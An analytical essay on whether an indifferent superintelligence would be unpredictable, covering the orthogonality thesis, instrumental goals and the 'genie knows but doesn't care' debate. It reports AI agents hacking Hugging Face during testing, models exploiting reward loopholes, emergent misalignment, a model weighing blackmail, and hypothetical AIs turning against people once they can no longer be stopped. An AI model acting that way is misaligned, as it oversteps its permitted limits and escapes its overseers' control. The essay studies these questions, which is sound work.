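# Indifference, alien goals and the predictability of superintelligent AI

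## The question and the four claims inside it

An artificial superintelligence would be an AI system far better than any human at predicting, planning and reaching goals across most domains. Nobody has built one. AI safety researchers have worried for decades that such a system would be hard to predict because its mind would be so unlike a human one, and people inside AI companies now share that worry. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that machine intelligence arises very differently from human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default.

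A superintelligence might understand people very well and still give their welfare no weight. Would that indifference make it unpredictable? People can easily assume so when they call it "alien", because the word can mean that a system is ignorant of people, doesn't care about them, behaves erratically or has hidden workings. Someone who means one of these can end up asserting all four.

### Intelligence, goals and alignment

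In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) identified what a long list of existing definitions had in common. They define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings. The definition doesn't need to mention learning or understanding, because an agent without them would fail in most environments. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), explains why they left out anything specific to humans. A machine can have senses, a body and surroundings unlike anything people experience. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, which is not much use when one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude.

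Intelligence in this sense is a skill, and the definition doesn't specify what the skill is for. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word in nearly the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He sets aside whether an agent's ends are wise or moral, because a system whose ends are neither could still greatly influence the world.

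Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in how much a system has to surpass. A petition against building it, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describes a system that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, explicitly includes economic and military capacities in its definition. Pachocki cares less about the threshold, because he thinks an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, whether or not it ever surpasses the rest.

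A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone files for their own sake. People file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Similarly, an AI with the final goal of calculating the digits of pi would want more computers because they would help it do so. Here, a system "wants" a result if it persistently steers towards it and works around obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

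Pachocki defines alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether the AI tries to accomplish the task it was given. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to general principles when instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unlike anything in its training. As an example of value alignment failing, he cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but they did other things that were out of bounds and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

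### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, the network processes an immense quantity of material, much of it text written by people, and predicts how each passage continues. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. In post-training, developers turn the base model into something like an assistant. They train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can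 be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Programmers write the training procedure, but nobody types in a final goal, which is why Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed".

### The argument in four steps

The common case for alarm runs like this:

1. A superintelligence need not share human nature.
2. People predict other minds by assuming that those minds are like their own.
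3. So people could not predict a superintelligence.
4. So people could not make a superintelligence safe.

For step 1, Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to other humans, but their brains have nearly the same architecture, so they are close together in that space. Even an extraterrestrial would probably have some motives we recognise, such as seeking food and avoiding injury, because it would have evolved, but an AI need not have any of them. This rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

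The words "need not" make step 1 a claim about what is possible, and a possibility alone cannot support a conclusion about what people could never do. MIRI makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Because that claim is about probability, it needs premises about how training works.

Step 2 is a claim about human psychology. Human brains evolved to predict other humans by imagining being them, according to *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. To show how this method can fail, the essay uses the old pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a beautiful woman. The artist imagined being the monster and, without noticing, gave it a man's taste in women.

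Researchers disagree about how much of everyday prediction works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes two accounts. On the simulation theory, a chess player guesses her opponent's next move by feeding the opponent's beliefs and aims into her own decision-making and seeing what move results. On the rival account, called "theory-theory", she draws on tacit knowledge about how minds work. That knowledge could in principle grow to cover a new kind of mind, whereas simulation requires the predictor to resemble her target in some ways. They need not share the same aims, though, because the target's aims are an input to the simulation. For example, a person can ask what she would do if all she wanted was to count grains of sand.

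In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a strong form of step 3. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" it will take, even if they know its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. If this proof works, superior ability alone is enough to establish step 3, whatever the system's goals, and steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary. The proof covers only exact actions, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. Bostrom defends step 1 but denies that step 3 follows from it.

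Step 4 depends on the unstated premise that making a system safe requires predicting it. The argument also doesn't specify how much prediction is needed, or of what. Yampolskiy concludes that "100% safe AI" is impossible, but he still thinks safer AI is worth striving for, because people can make some predictions about the systems they design. That conclusion is much weaker than step 4 seems to be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, step 4 fails even where step 1 holds.

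### Four claims and a case for each

The steps sound like one continuous thought partly because they are loosely worded. "Not sharing human nature" could mean failing to understand what people want, or understanding it and not caring. "Could not predict" is easily confused with "could not see inside". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, warned in a post quoted by CBS News that the AIs of the future will be "much smarter and harder to understand", which could mean harder to predict or harder to see inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two, listing the unpredictable emergence of new capabilities and the poorly understood inner workings of models as different technical problems.

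A system that does not understand people lacks an accurate picture of what they believe, want and will do. A thermostat has no such picture, since it holds no information about the household. Yet anyone can predict that it will heat below 20 degrees and stop above, and anyone with a screwdriver and a manual can find out why. Its lack of information also doesn't work against the household, because the setting tracks their comfort. The thermostat is an awkward example for separating understanding from caring, because it has no final goals in which human welfare could count. A toddler who brings a feverish parent a toy truck is a better example, because the toddler cares a lot but understands very little.

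Indifference means giving human welfare no weight among one's final goals, which is different from hostility or ignorance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched many millions of positions a second for winning moves without considering Kasparov's feelings. If Anyone Builds It points out that programmers understood the code in all its specifics, and every move served the same end, so the indifference was not a matter of opaque code or erratic behaviour. Deep Blue also had no model of people, but a perfect record of when Kasparov tires and where he blunders would have helped it win faster, not made it go easy on him. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction about superintelligence in that essay. They worry that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know".

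An agent can be unpredictable without being indifferent or having alien goals. Suppose a woman takes an old friend to dinner and tosses a fair coin to choose between his two favourite restaurants. She knows what he likes, cares whether he enjoys the evening, and has told him how she will decide, but he still has only an even chance of guessing where they will eat. Over a thousand such tosses, however, he could be about 95 per cent sure that heads would come up between 469 and 531 times.

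Even this simple case is unpredictable in one respect and quite predictable in another. The same is true of a chess engine, but in different respects. Someone playing Stockfish 17, a current engine, can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. This example, from If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, is the simplest instance of what alignment researchers call Vingean uncertainty. Unlike coin tosses, the engine's surprising moves lead toward a win. Calling a system "unpredictable" therefore means little without specifying whether its actions, outcomes or errors are unpredictable.

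Opacity is an observer's inability to tell from a system's workings why it does what it does. An opaque agent can still be predictable. Nobody can read a person's reasons off her neurons, but a colleague who has shared an office with her for twenty years can say that she will skip the Friday meeting and offer to cover for whoever is ill, because he knows what she wants and how she sees things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which someone who knows that Steve wants a banana, and that Steve believes the shop has some and his kitchen has none, can predict where Steve is going. An opaque agent can also understand people and care about them, as the woman in the office does. A system can also be readable and still hard to predict. Deep Blue's developers could read its program but, as Yampolskiy notes, did not know what it would decide on a given turn.

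The colleague and her officemate are both human, and an AI may lack that likeness to the people predicting it. The example doesn't show whether his forecasts rest on twenty years of watching her or on the likeness that step 2 describes.

Some of the four claims could be true while others are false, but this doesn't show that any real AI system is like that. A designer who can't see inside a system has one less way to predict what it will do, so opacity might well make systems less predictable in practice. Pachocki makes versions of three of the claims about current AI, each of which needs its own evidence: that nobody can assume it shares human principles, that it can be hard to be sure how it will act in situations unlike its training, and that its overall workings can't be described in a way people can fully understand.

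### Where each step comes up for testing

Step 1 comes first, with the question of whether high intelligence would bring humane goals with it. The next section distinguishes understanding people from caring about them, which determines what "not sharing human nature" has to mean. Two sections then cover steps 2 and 3, one on predicting a system smarter than its observer and one on predicting a system with goals unfamiliar to the observer. The report then returns to step 1 in more practical terms, covering whether present training methods could produce alien goals and how human-like current models are. Step 4 depends on why researchers fear alien goals and how human-like a safe system has to be. The evidence on errors is also relevant to step 3, but it concerns predicting mistakes instead of plans. The evidence on seeing inside capable systems is relevant to step 4, since inspection might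 make up for some of what we can't predict.

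## Whether intelligence determines goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are, in Bostrom's words, "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. The standard example is a brilliant planner that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it.

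Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it guides the agent's decisions, which may take some intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes it twenty years to check. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. These include impossible goals. An AI that wanted to disprove a basic law of logic would soon start looking for a contradiction in classical logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

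"Intelligence" here still has Bostrom's narrow meaning of skill at prediction and planning. Refusing to call a machine intelligent because its aims are worthless wouldn't make it any worse at achieving them.

Among humans, great intelligence doesn't guarantee good character. Armstrong lists scientists who ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton) and the murderous (Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber). Human minds form only a small cluster in Bostrom's space of possible minds, so the full range of goals is presumably much wider. The artist who drew the bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman overlooked this. In a passage that Bostrom quotes as a warning, Yudkowsky attributes the mistake to treating the woman's sexiness as a property of the woman herself. Someone who expects a superintelligence to find paperclips pointless may be making the same mistake about pointlessness. A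 moral realist, who thinks that there are objective moral truths, would reply that right and wrong differ from sexiness because any clear-sighted mind can discover them. Much of the dispute is about whether this is true, and whether discovering moral truths would change what the mind wants.

### Hume, Tuesdays and a challenge to deniers

The obvious objection to the thesis is that a highly intelligent agent would come to believe certain things, such as that killing is wrong, and that these beliefs would motivate it to act on them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate action. A woman who believes it is raining goes back for her umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could believe every truth about ethics without changing how it acts.

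Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might be able to motivate action by themselves, but a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A system might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate in this way. Or its architecture might be so strange that it has nothing like beliefs or desires, while its designers could still make it pursue any goal. Bostrom only sketches these possibilities, and some are easier to accept than others. It is hard to see how a system that outperforms people in virtually every domain would never form moral beliefs, since ethics is one of those domains. The overriding desire is much easier to imagine, because people often give in to such desires.

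Some goals seem irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, and he isn't mistaken about anything. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but he points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

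Some goals do interfere with intelligence. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) draws on the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain she will feel on future Tuesdays and so books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks this makes her bad at planning as well as odd, because she keeps thwarting her own goals. But she does so because her goals change twice a week, and an agent that wants paperclips every day doesn't have that problem.

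Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept that there is some goal, G, that no efficient agent in the real world could have. A rich, highly motivated human society that spent a million years trying to build an efficient AI with goal G would then have to fail. No pattern of rewards or evolutionary pressure could produce such an AI, and the society couldn't even organise itself to pursue G effectively. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe, and for a goal like making paperclips he seems to be right.

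His point about the society pursuing G is weaker than it looks, because a society might make paperclips only to escape some threat, in which case its final goal would be survival. The point about building an AI doesn't have this flaw, since the AI needn't share its builders' motives. A denier could also answer that he needs to rule out only one G, without saying which. That is logically correct, but to show that a superintelligence would be safe, he would have to rule out every goal that is bad for people.

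### Could a superintelligence reason its way to being good?

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the mathematician Olle Häggström examined four objections to Bostrom's theory. One is self-reference, the problem that leads Armstrong to exclude goals about the agent's own intelligence. Another is the physicist Max Tegmark's worry that a goal stated in human concepts may turn out to have no definite meaning in terms of physics. The others are moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström judged all four far from conclusive but thought they called for some humility about predictions based on the theory.

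Moral realism is the most serious of these objections to the orthogonality thesis. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings have better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that if Kant was right and Hume wrong, people would have less control over a superintelligence's values, but a more rational machine would have better values.

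In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) gives three conditions that must hold for intelligence to lead an agent to moral goals. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if all three conditions hold, a superintelligence would abandon the goal of making paperclips, and most of his own defence of the orthogonality thesis would fail.

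In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45 per cent for its rival, externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the real overlap smaller.

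Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. Suppose a professor writes excellent ethics papers and gives wise advice, but has no motivation to do what she calls right. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say she isn't sincerely judging anything to be right, because a sincere moral judgement has to come with some motivation. An internalist can likewise accept that a superintelligence might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and add only that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung notes "is not comforting".

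This is a good reply to internalism as a theory of what counts as a moral judgement. It doesn't refute Häggström's package, because he stipulates the stronger claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral truth and act on it. But that stipulation comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a survey showing that many philosophers are internalists isn't evidence for it. A 2015 Oxford University Press post adds the objection that even if Kant was right about rational agents with conscious goals, a machine might be superb at achieving its goals without having any conscious ones.

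A superintelligence that found the moral truth might still be dangerous to people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. If that view were objectively true, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so it would replace them. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way.

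Petersen tries to show how a superintelligence could be ethical, without assuming moral realism. He starts by noting that goals are vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or whether a clip does if it is 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it snaps at once. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is. But learning seems to need a standard of correctness, which then looks like the real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well all of an agent's goals and beliefs fit together. This seems closer to how people work out what they want from life than a fixed list of final goals is.

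He then argues that coherence extends beyond a single agent. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software that can copy, split and merge has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it has to see its descendants as continuing its goals. By the same logic, it continues the goals of its predecessors, including the humans who designed it. Those designers wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and paperclips are of no use to them if everyone is dead. The designers' goals also overlap with other people's, and an agent that tries to make everyone's goals cohere is more or less doing ethics.

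The argument is ingenious, but its step back to the designers doesn't seem to work. A man can understand exactly why his parents sent him to law school without wanting what they wanted for him. An AI could likewise treat its designers' intentions as a fact about its history without its own goals being any less coherent. Petersen admits that the argument might not apply to a precisely specified simple goal, in which case "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

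### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept both premises they find in the usual argument that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but deny that the two can be combined. The first premise is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. An adult playing chess with a small child can step back and ask what the game is for, and perhaps let the child win. A superintelligence with general intelligence could presumably question its own goals in the same way.

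Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI risk suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning. But they don't suppose it would ever think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that killing everyone has negative utility. The line between the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

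Häggström answers that there is no such line. AlphaGo+++ could consider all of these thoughts, but intelligence also involves rejecting false ones, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility, other things being equal. If the term means more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and do it anyway.

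He also explains why an agent that reflects on its final goal would tend to keep it. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would have to compare the two goals by its existing standard, the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal would almost always lead to more of them. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatened to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it found, but offered to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser rewrote its goal. The maximiser would accept because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

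The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't give up paperclips for a better goal. Häggström replied that its goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up" all along, not simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this argument is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

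People don't obviously have stable final goals, and they do change their minds about what to live for. Häggström suspects that this is partly because they can't see their goals clearly. Dung suggests that the proper human comparison is with drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Neither suggestion settles what an AI would be like. Developers train today's systems instead of writing goals into them, and the resulting goals could be as muddled as a person's. Häggström's argument works well for an agent with one explicit goal, but much less well for one that is still unsure what it wants.

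Müller and Cannon are right that an AI clever enough to escape human control could also think about ethics. But their argument requires that doing so would change the AI's goals, and they don't show that it would. They consider the possibility that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, and say that anyone who relies on this possibility must give a further argument. Hume's view of motivation is one such argument, though it is contested. Müller and Cannon also grant that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

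### Are language models an exception?

A more modest objection is that intelligence and good values tend to develop together, even if one can exist without the other. Dung reports a hypothesis of this kind from the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to everything else depend on each other, most systems that became superintelligent would acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that moral ability isn't the same as moral motivation, so a superintelligent system with moral abilities might still not care about acting morally.

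In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026), a systems theorist in Brussels, makes the stronger claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would face more sequences of moves than there are particles in the universe. Real intelligence therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that values direct its attention.

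Language models avoid the problem by producing plausible continuations of a text, which Heylighen thinks will reflect human values. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will write "wrong" or "evil" because people mostly do. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a model may propose clever new materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero. He adds that a language model has no drive to survive or dominate, because natural selection didn't shape it and its goals come from its users.

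The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way of picking out what matters, but not that this has to involve human ethics. Stockfish beats every human at chess without examining every possible sequence of moves, because it is very good at evaluating which positions lead to winning. A paperclip maximiser would need to be equally good at evaluating what leads to paperclips. Heylighen also argues that obsession with one goal would make an AI too inflexible to be very intelligent. But a fixed final goal doesn't have to limit an AI's choice of means, just as a woman who cares only about buying a house can still retrain, move city or start a business to get it.

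His account of plausibility also has a gap. He thinks the texts a model learns from are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels, court records and history books are full of them. A model that can predict such texts has learned how murderers think as well as how decent people judge them. How it uses that knowledge depends on the prompt and on its later training. Further training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly much more generally, which is called emergent misalignment, even though the model can still identify what people consider right.

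Capable models have also taken steps that, on Heylighen's account, their training should have made implausible. For example, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. Heylighen accepts that AI systems exploit loopholes in their rewards, that users can get around guardrails, and that a model trying to save its user's job might consider blackmailing the user's boss. He expects better guardrails to deal with the obvious cases, but models this knowledgeable wouldn't need guardrails if values were inseparable from knowledge.

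Still, his argument is partly right. A model that learns from an enormous amount of human writing starts out with detailed concepts of kindness, fairness and harm, and by default it will often respond as a decent person would. That is a reason to think such models are more likely than a randomly chosen mind to have humane goals, but it doesn't show that they must.

### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. In the same paper, he makes a separate claim about engineering, that an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI slide from the claim about what could exist to a much stronger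 one about what is likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

Even if humane minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, a superintelligence isn't almost certain to fall outside that fraction, because AI developers don't pick minds at random. As Armstrong points out, a specific team will build an AI with specific methods and aim at a narrow target among the possible goals. He takes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, mainly as a warning to such a team that high intelligence won't supply good goals by itself. The team could still miss its target, or hit it and then discover that the target wasn't what the team wanted.

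The goals an AI can end up with may also be limited. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström imagines an AI revising its final goal until it settles on one. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would always settle on the one true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. Häggström thinks there could instead be a moderate number of goals an AI might settle on, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to find out which of these are good and give the AI an initial goal close enough to one of them.

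How much freedom designers have also depends on how AI systems learn. Dung argues that reinforcement learning seems to fit the orthogonality thesis fairly well in practice, since developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward. In video games, some systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points without playing the game properly. But he says it is an open question whether developers could use just any reward to train the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence needs. If some rewards can't produce those abilities, very capable systems will have a narrower range of goals than the thesis allows.

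## Understanding people without caring about them

A system whose goals don't include people might still know a great deal about them. How it treated them would depend on both its knowledge and its goals, and the two are easier to distinguish in a small example than in a discussion of alien minds.

### One factory, four managers

Imagine a powerful AI that runs an aluminium plant upstream of a small town and wants to produce as much metal as possible. The plant also produces a toxic solvent, which the AI can either pay to filter or pipe into the river that the town drinks from. The AI has the same intelligence, budget and equipment in each version of the example, and only its relation to the residents changes.

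Suppose first that the system is ignorant of people. It knows its chemistry perfectly but doesn't know that anyone drinks from the river, or that people who fall ill hire lawyers. It uses the river because doing so is free, and doesn't foresee the lawsuit. An observer who knows about this gap can predict that the system will make mistakes wherever people matter, but can't always predict which ones. It might poison the town, then close for a week because it mistook a parade for a strike. Someone could also tell it about the drinking water. If it then stopped because the residents would be hurt, it cared about them all along, whereas carrying on would show that it was indifferent as well as ignorant.

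An indifferent system knows about the drinking water, which councillor will make trouble and which families have small children, but these facts matter to it only as far as they affect aluminium output. It compares the price of the filter with the likely cost of fines, lawsuits and blocked roads. If the fines are high enough, it buys the filter and the river stays clean. If the inspector retires and nobody replaces her, it stops paying for the filter. An observer who knows its goal and its options can foresee both decisions by making the same comparison. Bostrom warns of this kind of switch on a much larger scale. A system that wants digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying them would produce more digits.

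A hostile system wants the residents to suffer and will give up some aluminium to make that happen. It would poison the river even if the filter were free. If the whole town moved fifty miles away, a hostile system would look for another way to harm the residents, whereas an indifferent one would ignore them unless they still had something it could use. The residents can bargain with an indifferent system or get out of its way, but neither works against a hostile one.

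A caring system pays for the filter even if nobody would ever find out about the solvent. It may still be the hardest of the four to predict in detail, because the residents want clean water, jobs, quiet nights and a say in what happens to them, and these often conflict. The system might close the plant to protect their lungs and put half the town out of work. If it cares enough about the residents' health to outweigh the extra metal, an observer can be confident that it won't knowingly poison them, but much less confident about whether it will run a night shift.

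So indifference doesn't make the manager erratic. If anything, an indifferent manager is easier to forecast than a caring one, because it has fewer things to weigh. But it is hard to identify, because while the fines are high, both managers run the filter and answer the council's letters politely. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the circumstances, for example by pretending to abolish the fines, and a manager that understands people well might recognise the trick.

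### Does a superintelligence need to understand people?

People sometimes say that a superintelligence "need not understand" human psychology, which is true as a claim about its final goals. Wanting aluminium, or digits of pi, doesn't require an interest in people. Bostrom notes that an agent may not value knowledge for its own sake, and that information is worth nothing to it if it will never affect the agent's decisions. An agent with a reliable expert to ask may also have little need to know things itself.

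But information about people affects decisions for nearly any goal that an agent pursues among them. The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose the plant could send its lorries through the town at night. This would save $10,000 a week if the residents put up with the noise and cost $30,000 a week if they blocked the gates, and the system thinks the two equally likely. The night route then has an expected loss of $10,000 a week, so the system should stay out of town. If it could find out beforehand how the residents would react, it would use the route only if they would put up with the noise, for an expected gain of $5,000 a week. The information is therefore worth $5,000 a week to the system, even though it doesn't care whether the residents sleep.

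A new AI system would have the most reason to understand people while they could still stop it, because they run the power stations and chip factories and can switch machines off. It could later become so powerful that it no longer needed to understand them, much as a builder clearing a site doesn't need to study the ants. A system built from a language model would almost unavoidably learn to understand people, because pre-training makes it good at predicting human writing before developers give it any job.

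A superintelligence is therefore more likely to be indifferent to people than ignorant about them, but it remains unclear whether it is more likely to be indifferent than to care. An indifferent system might also understand some things about people much better than others, since the plant's manager has good reason to learn who will sue and very little reason to learn what the river means to the people who grew up beside it.

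### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known statement of indifference in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He imagined an AI with technology that could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goals. He wrote that such an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

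He later put the same thought in economic terms, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one. In the version Caplan (2016) quotes, leaving people alive would have an "opportunity cost" for a paperclip maximiser, because it would give up the paperclips it could have made from them. Caplan, though sceptical of some of the jargon, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But an indifferent system would also consider how hard it would be to remove people and what it would lose without them, so they would be safe as long as they were useful or hard to fight.

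In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, summed up the position as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He was answering the objection that an AI which took "make people happy" to mean "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be too stupid to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant, probably better than they did. But knowing what someone values is different from sharing those values. Many people, for example, know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without feeling that they are making a mistake.

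Bensinger objected to the natural remedy of making "do what we mean" the system's goal, because programmers would have to build that goal into an early version that wasn't yet clever enough to work out what they meant. By the time it was clever enough, it would already have some other goal and no reason to swap it for theirs. The objection rests partly on the assumption that the system would acquire its goal before it could understand what people meant. Language models have since weakened that assumption, because they can explain what people mean by "be helpful" or "don't hurt anyone" long before they are superintelligent.

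### Barnett's challenge

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand people and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. He explicitly denies saying, as people often think he did, that MIRI expected AIs not to understand human values and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, proved MIRI wrong.

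Barnett's claim is about a step between understanding human values and caring about them. To give an AI good goals, its makers need a way to specify which outcomes are good. He calls this the value identification problem. An AI that privately understands human values isn't enough to solve it, because the AI could lie about them or stay silent. The makers need something they can consult that judges a described outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close to this, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a sensible answer.

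He also cited evidence that people at MIRI had expected this step to be hard. One of Yudkowsky's essays describes a man who wishes for his mother to be further from a burning building. The wish comes true in a way that kills her, because it left out nearly everything he cared about. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally asked for.

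Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made them hard to get into an AI's preferences. He considered getting them into its predictions the easy part, and compared progress there to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another participant compared consulting GPT-4 to writing code that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The participant argued that this code would be just as easy to write and wouldn't solve any part of the alignment problem.

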